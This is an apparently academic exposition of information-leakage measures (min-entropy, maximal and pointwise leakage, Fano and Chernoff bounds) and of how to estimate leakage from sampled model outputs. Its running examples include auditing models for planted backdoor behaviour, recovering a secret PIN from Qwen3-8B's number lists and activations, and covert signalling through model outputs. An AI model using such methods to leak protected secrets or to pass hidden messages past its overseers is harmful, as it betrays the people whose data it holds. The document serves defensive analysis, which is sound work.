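The min-entropy leakage of the two-hint channel is never higher than that of the three-hint channel, whatever the prior. With equal priors, an observer names the word correctly 47% of the time with two hints and 50% with three. But an observer who only wants to know whether the word is "flag" can be right 2/3 of the time by always answering "no". The three-hint channel doesn't improve that accuracy, while the two-hint channel raises it to 25/36, or 69%.

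*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) examines the corresponding question for mutual information, whether a channel with more of it than another under every prior is better for every purpose. Symmetric and erasure channels show that it isn't. Take a yes/no property, a symmetric channel that is right 60% of the time, and an erasure channel that reveals the truth 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. Under any prior, the erasure channel removes 10% of the property's entropy, and the symmetric channel removes at most 4%. Yet when both answers are equally likely, an observer with a single guess is right 60% of the time with the symmetric channel and 55% with the erasure channel.

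The theorem also assumes that the observer can carry out any calculation. McIver and colleagues illustrate this with a secret prime number p. One program prints p², and another prints p multiplied by a slightly longer random prime. Each output determines p, so an observer with unlimited computing power can always recover it, and the two programs leak equally under every gain function. A real observer can quickly take the square root of p², but would have to factor the other program's output, which is believed to be infeasible when the primes are large.

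## What can be claimed when the prior or the property of interest is unknown?

An auditor of a newly trained model may have no good reason to choose one prior over another, and a defender often can't know which fact an attacker wants to learn. In both cases, the channel alone gives an upper limit on min-entropy leakage. This limit is the base-2 logarithm of the total obtained by adding up each column's largest entry.

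### The worst prior

Braun and colleagues proved this limit for a single guess at X. Under any given prior, min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of

(the sum over all y of the largest P(x) × P(y | x)) / (the largest P(x))

Replacing every P(x) in the numerator with the largest one can only raise this ratio. The largest P(x) then cancels, which leaves

the sum over all y of the largest P(y | x)

This expression doesn't contain the prior. If all values are equally likely, the replacement changes nothing, so a uniform prior reaches the limit.

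In the three-word example, the largest entry in each column is 2/3. These entries sum to 2, so the limit is 1 bit, and a hint can at most double the chance of guessing the word, whatever the prior.

The test for planted behaviour raises an alarm for 90% of models with the behaviour and 5% of clean ones. Its column maxima are 0.9 for an alarm and 0.95 for no alarm, so its leakage under any prior is at most log₂ 1.85, or about 0.89 bits. The leakage reaches this limit under a uniform prior, where the test would raise the auditor's accuracy from 50% to 92.5%, but it is zero at the true prior of 1%. The more cautious test detects half of the planted behaviours and raises no false alarms. Its column maxima are 0.5 and 1, so its limit is lower, at 0.58 bits, even though it leaks slightly more than the first test at the 1% prior. Ranking tests by their worst-case leakage can therefore reverse their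 order at the true prior.

Additive leakage is harder to bound, because a uniform prior doesn't always maximize it. Suppose a model always hints at metal when the word is gold, always hints at the sky when it is moon, and gives either hint with equal probability when it is flag. If the three words are equally likely, a hint raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3. If flag is impossible and the other two are equally likely, the chance rises from 1/2 to 1, a larger increase.

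Braun and colleagues showed that the maximum difference always occurs at a prior spread evenly over some subset of the values. But n values have 2^n − 1 nonempty subsets, and Issa and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether the maximum exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. They offer a simple bound instead. If the ratio can't exceed 2^L, the difference can't exceed 1 − 2^−L. When L is 1 bit, the bound is 50 percentage points, which the last example reaches.

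### Any goal without negative gains

The same limit applies to observers who want something other than one exact guess. Alvim and colleagues showed that, for any prior and any gain function without negative values, the g-leakage is at most the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima. Mestel calls this result the "miracle" theorem.

For each output y, posterior g-vulnerability takes the largest sum over x of P(x) × P(y | x) × g(w, x) that any guess w can achieve, then adds these maxima. The proof again uses a replacement. Replacing P(y | x) with the largest entry in its column can't lower the total if the gains aren't negative. That entry doesn't depend on x, so it can move outside the sum over x, and the maximum of the remaining sum is the prior g-vulnerability. Posterior g-vulnerability is therefore at most the prior g-vulnerability times the sum of the column maxima. Zarrabian and Sadeghi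 (2024), in *A Generalization of Axiomatic Approach to Information Leakage*, state the result for all priors and gain functions together, and note that a uniform prior with one exact guess reaches the maximum.

In the database of 1,000 users with 10-bit passwords, the program can print 1,024,000 combinations of name and password. Each has a maximum probability of 1/1,000, so these maximums sum to 1,024 and the limit is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The attacker who would accept any user's password gains all 10 bits, and no other goal covered by the theorem allows a larger gain.

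The proof fails when wrong guesses are penalized. Suppose a correct guess of the secret word scores 1 and a wrong guess scores −0.49. The average score is 0.0067 before a hint and 0.503 after it, about 75 times as much, although the sum of the column maxima is 2. The theorem also doesn't cover the auditor's table of losses, where the test cut the expected loss by a factor of 2.9, which is more than 1.85.

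### Maximal leakage

The defender may not even know which property the attacker wants to guess. Issa and colleagues give the example of SSH, a remote login program that sends each keystroke as soon as the user types it. An eavesdropper sees the timing of the packets and wants to learn the password. The timing depends on the password in a way too complicated for the designer to write down.

Let U be the property the attacker wants. The only requirement is that U affects the output through X alone, so that someone who already knew X would learn nothing more about U from the output. Maximal leakage is the largest min-entropy leakage about any such U. It might seem impossible to compute, because even a yes/no X can require a U with arbitrarily many values. But Issa and colleagues proved that it equals

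log₂ (the sum over all y of the largest P(y | x) among the possible values of x)

where a value is possible if its prior probability is above zero.

Half of the proof repeats the replacement step. The joint probability of u and y is the sum over x of P(x) × P(u | x) × P(y | x), which is at most P(u) times the largest entry in column y. Taking the largest joint probability for each output y and adding these up shows that no U can leak more than the formula gives.

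The other half constructs a U that reaches the limit, by splitting each value of X into pieces as probable as its least likely value. The test for planted behaviour gives a natural case. Imagine 100 models, exactly one of which has the behaviour. Someone picks a model at random and tests it, and an observer who knows which model has the behaviour must name the one that was picked. Without the result, the observer is right 1% of the time. With it, the observer names the model with the behaviour after an alarm and any clean model otherwise, and is right

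0.01 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 1.85%

of the time. The test leaks nothing to someone who makes one guess at whether the behaviour is present, but the full 0.89 bits to someone guessing which model it was. (If the probabilities don't divide evenly, some values have a smaller leftover piece, which doesn't affect the result.)

Issa and colleagues found that the limit stays the same if the attacker chooses what to guess after seeing the output, has several guesses, or values some answers more than others. An attacker who needs only an approximate answer can't exceed it either. The gain for a particular property can be below the limit, as it was for the observer who had two guesses at the secret word and gained only 0.32 bits from a hint. But if each word stands for ten equally likely phrases, two guesses at the phrase succeed 2/30 of the time before a hint and 4/30 after it, which is again a gain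 of 1 bit.

Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2023), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, consider an observer who may guess at random and whose gain depends on the probability of guessing correctly. Maximal leakage is still an upper bound for every non-negative gain of this kind. The bound is exact if the gain is concave in that probability and its slope at zero is positive and finite.

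Maximal leakage is also never below mutual information, whereas ordinary min-entropy leakage can be. Let r be P(y | x) / P(y), the factor by which output y changes the probability of x. Mutual information is the average of log₂ r, which is at most the logarithm of the average of r. For each output, the average of r is at most its largest value over x. Multiplying that largest value by P(y) gives the column maximum, so averaging the largest values over outputs gives the sum in the formula, whose logarithm is maximal leakage.

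Maximal leakage can exceed mutual information by an arbitrarily large factor. If the two values of a yes/no property are equally likely and an output is right about it 51% of the time, the maximal leakage is 0.0286 bits and the mutual information is 0.00029 bits. The ratio is about 99 in this case, and it grows without limit as the accuracy approaches 50%.

### Why Shannon capacity is not a safe upper limit

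Issa and colleagues argue that a defender who relies on Shannon capacity may not be cautious enough, even though capacity assumes a sender who does everything possible to help the receiver. The three-word channel has a capacity of 1/3 bit, but a hint can leak 1 bit.

The gap between maximal leakage and capacity comes from which properties are counted. If only properties that the observer can recover with as small a chance of error as desired are counted, the largest leakage per use, over many independent uses of the channel and any prior, is exactly the capacity. Maximal leakage also counts properties that the observer remains very unlikely to guess, even if the output improves that chance only slightly.

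Suppose a model gives one hint about each of 300 separate random words. The chance of naming all 300 rises from (1/3)^300 to (2/3)^300, a factor of 2^300, but is still only about 10^−53. A sender who chose the words could reliably transmit a little under 100 bits. Capacity is therefore the right measure for two parties who secretly communicate through a model's outputs, but it is too low to serve as a limit on what an attacker without an accomplice can gain.

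### What the guarantee costs

A limit that covers every prior and property can be far above the leakage in a particular case. For example, the limit is 0.89 bits for the test that has zero leakage at the true prior. The limit can also be useless for continuous quantities. If a secret can be any real number and a defender adds independent continuous noise to it, maximal leakage is infinite however strong the noise is, because there are infinitely many values far enough apart to distinguish easily.

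This can change which defence looks best. In a simple model of the SSH problem, Issa and colleagues compared holding each packet for a random time with releasing packets together at regular intervals. At the same average delay, random holding had a maximal leakage of about 2.9 bits per packet and regular release about 2.2.

Maximal leakage also depends on which values are possible, but not on how probable each one is. The test's maximal leakage is zero if no model can have the planted behaviour, but 0.89 bits whether one model in a billion has it or half of them do. An auditor therefore needs to decide which values to rule out completely, but doesn't need an exact prior.

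The limit also applies only to the average over outputs. Suppose a model prints a randomly chosen secret four-digit PIN about once in 10,000 answers and otherwise reveals nothing about it. Its maximal leakage is 1 bit, so the average chance of guessing the PIN only doubles, but anyone who sees an answer containing the PIN learns it.

### The leak from a single output

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, make the same point by comparing the original three-word channel with this one:

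| Secret word | Metal hint | Sky hint | Cloth hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| flag | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The column maxima are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so maximal leakage is 1 bit in both channels. But here a cloth hint reveals the word with certainty, which no hint does in the original channel.

Their alternative, pointwise maximal leakage, applies to one output y. It is

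log₂ (the largest P(x | y) / P(x) among the possible values of x)

Maximal leakage is the most that the output can leak about any property that affects it only through X, and Saeidian and colleagues proved that allowing any non-negative gain function gives the same number. With equal priors, the metal hint appears 1/2 of the time and leaks 1 bit (a ratio of 2), the sky hint appears 1/3 of the time and leaks 0.58 bits (a ratio of 1.5), and the cloth hint appears 1/6 of the time and leaks 1.58 bits (a ratio of 3). The average ratio, weighted by how often each hint appears, is 2. The maximal leakage is the logarithm of this average, as it is for every channel.

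In the planted-behaviour test with a 1% prior, an alarm leaks 3.9 bits and no alarm leaks 0.013 bits. The observer who has to name one of the 100 models succeeds 15.4% of the time after an alarm, compared with 1% before it.

A defender can require a low value for every output, which *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) describes as an almost-sure guarantee. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) applies the measure to published counts, where X is an entire database. A weaker requirement allows exceptions with a small total probability. Saeidian and colleagues warn that later processing can violate this weaker requirement. For example, merging a rare, very revealing output with part of a harmless one can produce an output that is too common to count as an exception but still leaks too much.

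Unlike maximal leakage, the pointwise version depends on the prior. Issa and colleagues removed this dependence by taking the largest leakage over all outputs and priors. The result equals local differential privacy, a standard measure of how much more likely any output can be under one value of the hidden property than under another.

| Channel | Min-entropy leakage | Maximal leakage | Most revealing output | Most revealing output, worst prior |
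|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three words, equal priors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Second channel, equal priors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | unlimited |
| Planted-behaviour test, 1% prior | 0 | 0.89 bits | 3.9 bits | 4.2 bits |

The second channel has no limit in the last column because some hints are impossible for some words. If flag had a prior probability of one in a billion, a cloth hint would make it a billion times more likely.

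### When one output seems to leak less than nothing

For a known goal, measuring a single output by the change in the observer's best expected gain can give a negative value, even though the observer has learned something. For example, when gold has a prior probability of 8/10, a sky hint lowers the chance that the best guess is right from 80% to 62%.

Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, explain that in this comparison the prior both determines the observer's initial choice and is the standard for judging it. Once the output is known, the posterior is a better standard, so they judge both the old choice and the new one by the posterior and define the leak as the difference in expected gain.

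After the sky hint, the observer still guesses gold, so the leakage for a single guess is zero. For a forecaster scored with the logarithmic score, the leakage is 0.24 bits, although the entropy has risen by 0.32 bits. This measure is never negative, and its average over all outputs is the ordinary additive leakage.

In their yes/no example, a company answers questions about a health database, such as whether it contains a case of a certain disease. To protect patients, a program reports the true answer with probability 2/3 and the opposite otherwise. Both answers are equally likely beforehand. An attacker who sees "yes" therefore guesses "yes", with a 2/3 chance of being right.

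The engineers then add a second step that leaves "no" unchanged and turns "yes" into "no" half the time. Suppose that it changes this "yes" to "no". An attacker who sees only the final answer guesses "no", with a 5/9 chance of being right. The usual measure has fallen from 2/3 to 5/9, so the database seems safer. But if the true answer is "no", an attacker who saw the original "yes" would guess wrong, while one who sees the final "no" guesses right. Given the true answer, which the engineers know, the attacker's chance of success has risen from 0 to 1.

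Both 2/3 and 5/9 are correct probabilities given what each attacker saw, but it is a mistake to use them to compare the two systems in this run, because the 2/3 covers only cases in which the first step produced "yes", while the 5/9 also includes cases in which it produced "no". Averaged over all runs, the second step lowers the attacker's success rate from 66.7% to 58.3%.

To use the new measure, the analyst must know whose information is better. The analyst can't tell this from the two sets of probabilities alone, because the calculated leak is zero or more whichever set is treated as the better informed. Soares and colleagues determine it from how the outputs were produced. Someone who sees an output before further processing knows at least as much, on average, as someone who sees only the processed version.

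## How does leakage add up over many outputs?

An observer can often collect many outputs while the hidden property stays the same. The mutual information from N outputs is at most N times the maximum from one output, so a reliable guess requires some minimum number of outputs. The observer usually needs more than this minimum, and the actual number depends on how quickly the chance of a wrong guess falls as outputs accumulate.

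### At most N times as much

By the chain rule, the information from a series of outputs is what the first provides, plus what the second adds once the first is known, and so on. Suppose the outputs are independent of each other given X, as when the observer starts a new chat for every question and the context never changes. Then

I(X; Y₁, ..., Y_N) ≤ I(X; Y₁) + ... + I(X; Y_N)

The left side equals the entropy of the whole series minus its entropy given X. Because the outputs are independent given X, the second entropy equals the sum of the outputs' separate entropies given X. The first is at most the sum of their separate entropies without conditioning on X. The right side exceeds the left by the overlap between outputs, which it includes more than once.

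The bound can fail without independence. A model could print a random bit in one answer, then print the same bit in the next if X is "no" and the opposite bit if X is "yes". Each answer alone reveals nothing about X, but the two together reveal it completely.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, combine the sum with Fano's inequality to prove that a given number of observations is too few. If X has M equally likely values and the observer accepts an error of at most e, then

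N ≥ (log₂ M − h(e) − e × log₂ (M − 1)) / (the largest mutual information from one output)

For a fair yes/no property and a symmetric channel whose output is right 60% of the time, one output provides 0.02905 bits. Guessing the property with a 1% error rate requires 1 − h(0.01) = 0.919 bits, so the observer needs at least 0.919 / 0.02905 = 31.6 outputs, which rounds up to 32.

The best strategy here is a majority vote, which needs about 130 outputs to reach 1% error. The gap between the minimum from Fano's inequality and what a majority vote needs widens for smaller errors. The numerator can't exceed 1 bit for a yes/no property, so the minimum never rises above 35 outputs, even for an error of one in a billion, where a majority vote needs nearly 900.

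### How fast the error falls

The chance of a correct guess doesn't rise with every output. With the 60% channel, a second output leaves the chance at 60%, because the guess stays the same if the two outputs agree and the vote is tied if they disagree. A third output raises it to 64.8%. But mutual information almost doubles with the second output, from 0.029 to 0.057 bits.

Over many outputs, the error falls exponentially. For two equally likely values, the ideal observer's error is half the sum, over every possible series of outputs, of the smaller of its two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers a and b is never more than a^λ × b^(1−λ), for any λ between 0 and 1. After this replacement, the sum over series splits into N identical factors, so

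error ≤ 1/2 × c^N

where c is the smallest value, over all λ, of

the sum over all y of P(y | yes)^λ × P(y | no)^(1−λ)

The Chernoff information is log₂ (1/c). For the 60% channel, the best λ is 1/2, so c = 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.980 and the Chernoff information is 0.0294 bits. The bound guarantees an error below 1% after 192 outputs. The number of outputs actually needed is lower because the error also contains a factor that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. No strategy can improve the exponential rate, however, and in the long run each tenfold reduction in the error takes about 113 more outputs.

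The Chernoff information is close to the mutual information here, as it is for any weak symmetric channel, but in general either can be larger. The original three-word channel has 0.333 bits of mutual information and 0.263 bits of Chernoff information. An erasure channel that reveals an equally likely yes/no property 20% of the time has 0.2 bits of mutual information and 0.322 bits of Chernoff information.

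That erasure channel also lets an observer guess correctly 60% of the time from one output. After N outputs, the observer has to guess blindly only if none of them revealed the answer, so the probability of error is 1/2 × 0.8^N. It drops below 1% after 18 outputs, compared with about 130 for the symmetric channel. The two channels have the same min-entropy leakage per output, so a defender can't see this difference from that measure. Mutual information per output is about seven times as high for the erasure channel, which is close to the ratio between the numbers of outputs needed.

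When X has more than two values, the pair of rows that is hardest to tell apart sets the rate, which is the smallest Chernoff information between any two rows. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2020) proved that mutual information, capacity and maximal leakage all approach their final values at this rate as the number of outputs grows, although those final values differ.

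Boreale and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it between randomly chosen members of a group. Their example has 20 honest members and 5 corrupt ones. When a corrupt member receives the message from an honest one, the honest one is the true sender with probability 46.8%, and each of the other 19 honest members is the sender with probability 2.8%. If the same person keeps sending, the probability of guessing the sender wrongly tends to zero. Their general bound guarantees that it is below 1% after 1,000 messages. Adding up the Chernoff bounds for all pairs of possible senders shows that 25 messages are enough if every member is equally likely to be the sender beforehand.

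### Where the leak stops

An observer cannot distinguish two values whose rows in the channel are identical, however many outputs they see. Boreale and colleagues proved that, as outputs accumulate, posterior vulnerability tends to a limit that depends only on the prior and on which values have identical rows. If values with identical rows are grouped together, the limit is the sum of each group's largest prior probability, because an observer with unlimited outputs learns which group contains the true value and guesses that group's most probable member.

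If M values are equally likely and form K groups, the limit is K/M and the min-entropy leakage tends to log₂ K. For example, if a model gave exactly the same hints for moon as for flag, an observer could name the word correctly at most 2/3 of the time. A deterministic program reaches the limit with one output, so running it again adds nothing.

In the original three-word channel all the rows differ, so the observer eventually becomes certain under any prior. When gold has a prior probability of 8/10, one hint has zero min-entropy leakage, but two hints together raise the chance of success from 80% to 84.4%, a leakage of 0.078 bits. Under a fixed prior, total min-entropy leakage can therefore exceed the sum of the leakages from each hint, so the sum bound for mutual information has no equivalent here. Maximal leakage does have a sum bound, but Wu and colleagues call both bounds weak because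 the sums keep growing while the true leakage levels off.

Repeating one question also leaks less than asking different ones. The order of repeated answers carries no information, so an observer needs only to count how often each answer appeared. N yes-or-no answers can produce only N + 1 different counts. Boreale and colleagues cite Köpf and Smith's result that these answers can multiply the chance of guessing one of many equally likely values by at most N + 1. Asking one yes-or-no question twenty times can therefore make a PIN at most 21 times easier to guess, whereas 14 different questions could identify it.

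The final limit may also be irrelevant in practice. In one of Boreale and colleagues' examples, a program's secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Values 0 and 1 share almost all the probability, and 2 and 3 each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Value 2 produces the same outputs as 0, and value 3 differs from 1 by only 0.001 percentage points in two output probabilities. The observer's error tends to one in a billion, but reaching that limit takes around a hundred billion runs because the observer has to distinguish 3 from 1. An observer who ignores value 3 has an error of about two in a billion after 350 runs.

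### A theorem that requires too many outputs

Kaneko and Baldwin state a different minimum. According to their theorem, an observer who accepts an error of at most e needs at least log₂ (1/e) / I outputs, where I is the largest mutual information one query can provide. They say this holds for any kind of hidden property. The table tests it on a fair yes/no property with an accepted error of 1%, for which log₂ (1/e) is 6.64 bits.

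| Channel | Mutual information per output | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Minimum from the theorem | Outputs that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 0.029 bits | 32 | 229 | about 130 |
| Reveals the answer 20% of the time | 0.2 bits | 5 | 34 | 18 |
| Always right | 1 bit | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The theorem is wrong in all three cases. For a yes/no property, the proof has these steps:

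1. By Fano's inequality and the chain rule, h(e) is at least H(X) − N × I.
2. For the accepted error, h(e) is less than log₂ (1/e).
3. Therefore N × I is at least log₂ (1/e).

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, which imply only that N × I is more than H(X) − log₂ (1/e). With a fair yes/no property and a 1% error, this lower bound is 1 − 6.64 = −5.64 bits, which rules out nothing. For such a property, the first step implies that N × I must be at least 1 − h(e). That is never more than 1 bit, because the property has only 1 bit of entropy, so the observer can't need 6.64 bits of information about it.

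Kaneko and Baldwin also prove that, for K equally likely values, N × I must be at least (1 − e) × log₂ K − 1, where e is the accepted error. When this bound exceeds log₂ (1/e), their theorem holds but is weaker than the bound. For a random four-digit PIN and a 1% error, the bound requires 12.2 bits and the theorem requires 6.64. If the accepted error is below about 1 in 5,000, the theorem no longer follows from the bound for a PIN either.

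### A PIN from twenty lists

The PIN experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows weak evidence accumulating in a real model, Qwen3-8B. The unrelated requests were for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999. The strict filter discarded every list that contained the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

To rank the candidate PINs, the observer needs the model's weights and the wording of its instructions. Log-probabilities add up over lists, so weak evidence for the true PIN in each list can become strong evidence overall.

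A single list was enough to distinguish between four particular PINs and no PIN at all 77.2% of the time, before any filtering, where guessing would give 20%. Finding one PIN among 10,000 took many more. The researchers first tried different numbers of lists on 12 PINs:

| Lists | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINs recovered exactly | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| PINs in the top five | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

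An ideal observer never does worse on average with more lists, so the dips in the first row come from the small number of PINs and from shortcuts in the search. Scoring every candidate on 20 lists would have taken 200,000 computations per PIN, so the main method scored only a pool of 250 to 320 promising candidates. A second method missed different PINs, and alternating between the two methods' guesses found 8 of the 12 PINs within two guesses and all 12 within 50.

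The researchers then fixed the main method at about 20 lists and tested it on 50 new PINs. It ranked 24 of them first, 36 in the top five and 42 in the top ten. Four of the misses were PINs that never entered the pool, so an exhaustive search might have done better. The observer could also have used the filter by ruling out every candidate that appeared, or nearly appeared, in a retained list.

The 48% success rate corresponds to the min-entropy leakage of 12.2 bits given earlier, out of a possible 13.3. With only 50 PINs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 35% to 61%, but the corresponding leakage ranges only from 11.8 to 12.6 bits.

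The same success rate guarantees much less mutual information. With an error of 52%, Fano's inequality gives

13.29 − h(0.52) − 0.52 × log₂ 9,999 ≈ 5.4 bits

This is the least mutual information that could produce 24 correct guesses out of 50. It would be the actual value only if the lists revealed nothing further when the first guess was wrong, and the top-five and top-ten results show that they do reveal more. Given the lists, the PIN's position in the observer's ranking determines the PIN, so the remaining uncertainty can't exceed the entropy of that position. The true PIN was first 48% of the time, in places 2 to 5 another 24%, in places 6 to 10 another 12%, and lower 16%. The entropy is therefore at most 4.7 bits, the value if every place within each range is equally likely. This puts the mutual information at 8.6 bits or more, assuming these rates hold for PINs in general.

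The sum bound implies that if 20 independent lists together provide at least 8.6 bits, one list must provide at least 0.43 bits on average. A defender who looked only at attempts with one to three lists might have missed this leakage, because none of those attempts recovered a PIN exactly.

Stronger instructions reduced the leak but didn't stop it. In the test with four PINs and a control, telling the model to act as if there were no password lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 50.4%, and warning it of an audit for leaks lowered it to 44.0%. Adding random noise to the probabilities of number tokens cut recovery from 4 of 6 PINs to 1 or none, though the runs with noise also used less precise weights. Such defences can force an observer to collect more lists, but they don't change the limit on what the observer can eventually learn unless they make the output probabilities identical for different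 PINs. Asking for numbers from 1 to 10 came close to doing this, because the model gave nearly the same list each time, and accuracy fell to the 20% expected from guessing.

The attack also depends heavily on the model. It recovered 1 of 6 PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of 6 from OLMo-2-7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with either of these models worked much worse than scoring them with Qwen itself, so an observer without the right weights would need another way to estimate the channel.

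The activations revealed more than the text did. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a probe for each digit on activations from 90 PINs and tested it on 30 others. At the first generated token, the best probe identified the first digit 97.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best accuracies for the four digits averaged about 80%. As controls, a probe trained on activations from runs without a password scored 4.2%, and one trained on shuffled labels scored 13.5%. For Phi-3.5-Mini, the first-digit probe was always right, even though recovery from that model's lists mostly failed.

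The researchers also changed the activations directly. Adding the average difference between activations with and without a PIN raised detection by up to 80 percentage points, and removing it lowered detection by up to 50 points. These were the largest effects found in a search over PINs, layers and strengths, but the average effect was about zero. They are evidence that particular internal directions can influence the leak, but not that removing one would be a reliable defence.

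### Choosing questions and when to stop

An observer who can stop at any time needs fewer outputs on average than one who collects a fixed number. With the 60% channel, the observer can stop as soon as one answer leads by 12. Each output multiplies or divides the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so a lead of 12 means odds of about 130 to 1 and an error of 0.8%. This takes 59 outputs on average, less than half as many as a majority vote with a fixed number.

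The calculation should divide log₂ (1/e) by the relative entropy between the two rows, not by the mutual information. The relative entropy is the average evidence per output in favour of the true value. Here it is 0.117 bits, four times the mutual information, so the estimate is 6.64 / 0.117 = 57 outputs, which is close to the actual average.

An observer who uses earlier answers to choose the next question can sometimes learn a secret with far fewer questions. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* gives an example with numbered envelopes. One envelope contains a secret bit, and each of the others contains a slip with the number of the envelope that holds the bit. An observer who can use the first slip to choose the next envelope needs to open at most two. With 1,024 envelopes, an observer who must fix the order in advance may need to open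 1,023.

Now replace the bit with a random 100-bit key, and let X be the key together with its location. Opening one envelope reveals the 10-bit location and, very occasionally, the key as well, for an average of 10.1 bits. Two well-chosen envelopes reveal all 110 bits, rather than twice the average, 20.2, because the first slip changes the observer's probabilities and opening the right envelope then reveals the other 100 bits.

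Scarlett and Cevher warn about this mistake. The sum bound still holds if each term uses the observer's probabilities when that question is asked, but not if every term uses the original prior. Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem allows questions that depend on earlier answers, but its proof measures each query's leakage under the original prior, so the chain-rule step also fails for such questions.

Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, give a lower bound for an observer who chooses both the questions and when to stop. When X has many values and the accepted error e is small, the average number of outputs is at least roughly

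H(X) / I_max + log₂ (1/e) / D_max

I_max is the largest mutual information that any question can provide under any prior, and D_max is the largest relative entropy between any two rows for the same question. The first term covers narrowing down the candidates, and the second covers confirming the most likely one. The bound assumes that no single answer can rule out a value completely.

Maximal leakage avoids the problem with changing probabilities because it doesn't depend on how probable the possible values are. For each series of answers, the largest probability of the whole series under any value of X is at most the product of the largest probabilities for the separate answers. Adding up these products, starting with the last question, shows that N questions leak at most N times the maximal leakage of the worst question, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Published results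 of this kind are rare. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024), which covers the family of measures that includes maximal leakage, mentions such bounds only for maximal leakage with a yes/no property.

*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* proves that, with unlimited outputs, choosing questions in response to earlier answers gives the same maximum leakage as using a fixed list, provided each answer depends only on X and the current question. With a limited number of outputs, someone who adaptively asks at most n questions, chosen from k different ones, learns no more than someone who asks each of the k questions n times, because the larger set of answers includes every answer the adaptive questioner could have used.

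This bound is useful for a database with three permitted queries, where a fixed plan is at most three times as long as an adaptive one, but much less useful for a language model, which accepts an enormous number of different prompts. Adapting prompts to earlier answers doesn't always help in practice. When Fairoze and colleagues chose each prompt from the digits already recovered, success on four-digit secrets rose from 44% with fixed prompts to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 44% to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

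## How are these quantities estimated from samples of a model?

An observer who doesn't know the channel can collect samples, each pairing a value of the hidden property with the model's output. The observer usually trains a decoder on some of the samples and tests it on the rest. The decoder's test accuracy estimates posterior vulnerability, and subtracting its cross-entropy from the entropy of the hidden property gives an estimate of mutual information. Apart from sampling error, both estimates can be too low but not too high.

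### Two lower bounds

A decoder is a guessing strategy, so its true accuracy can't exceed posterior vulnerability. Its accuracy on the test samples is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy, as long as nobody used those samples to train or choose the decoder.

For mutual information, the decoder has to give a probability q(x | y) to every value. Its cross-entropy is the average of log₂ (1 / q(x | y)) over the test samples, where x is the true value. This is the forecaster's logarithmic score with the sign reversed. By the Gibbs inequality its true average is at least H(X | Y), so

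I(X; Y) ≥ H(X) − cross-entropy

*Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) uses this difference to estimate how much information speech models retain about words and phonemes.

Both estimates are averages over N test samples. If every term lies in a range of width B, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within this distance of the measured one:

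B × √(ln (2/δ) / (2N))

For accuracy, every term is 0 or 1, so B = 1 and 100 test samples give a 95% margin of 13.6 percentage points. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the same interval for cross-entropy, with B as the largest possible loss. That loss is infinite if the decoder can give the true value a probability of zero, so the analyst needs to cap it, for example by mixing 99% of the decoder's forecast with 1% of a uniform forecast. For a two-digit secret, every value then has a probability of at least 1/10,000, so no loss exceeds 13.3 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits to the cross-entropy. The margin is 1.8 bits with 100 test samples and 0.18 bits with 10,000.

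These margins assume independent samples, so ten answers about each of 100 secrets count as 100 samples, not 1,000. The margins also assume a single decoder. An analyst who tries k decoders on the same test samples and reports the best one should replace δ with δ/k.

Estimating the channel by counting how often each output occurs has the opposite bias, toward overestimating leakage. Suppose 1,000 sampled answers are all different. If the analyst computes leakage from those same samples, every answer appears to identify its secret, even if the answers have nothing to do with the secrets. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) compared the two approaches on real locations in San Francisco, disguised with random noise. In one case, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. A tool based on counting estimated 2.59 bits, while the paper's own tool, which tests a decoder on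 held-out samples, estimated 1.86.

### Why a low estimate doesn't show that little leaks

A low estimate can mean that the outputs reveal little or that the decoder is poor. A confidence interval doesn't distinguish the two, because it covers only the decoder's performance.

One decoder in F-BLEAU is a nearest-neighbour rule, which guesses the secret paired with the most similar training output. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, this rule came within 5% of the true Bayes error after 333 samples, while counting needed 35,016. But Cherubin and colleagues also built a system in which neighbouring outputs always came from different secrets, and there the nearest-neighbour rule needed more samples than counting. They relate this to the No Free Lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible channels, no learning method predicts the secrets behind unseen outputs better than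 any other, including random guessing. So no estimator is guaranteed to reach a given accuracy after a fixed number of samples on every channel.

As an extreme example, suppose someone sorts all possible long answers at random into two lists. A model with a planted behaviour uses only the first list, and a clean model uses only the second. An ideal observer who knows the lists can always tell which model produced an answer. But an auditor with a million samples has almost certainly never seen the next answer before, so can only guess.

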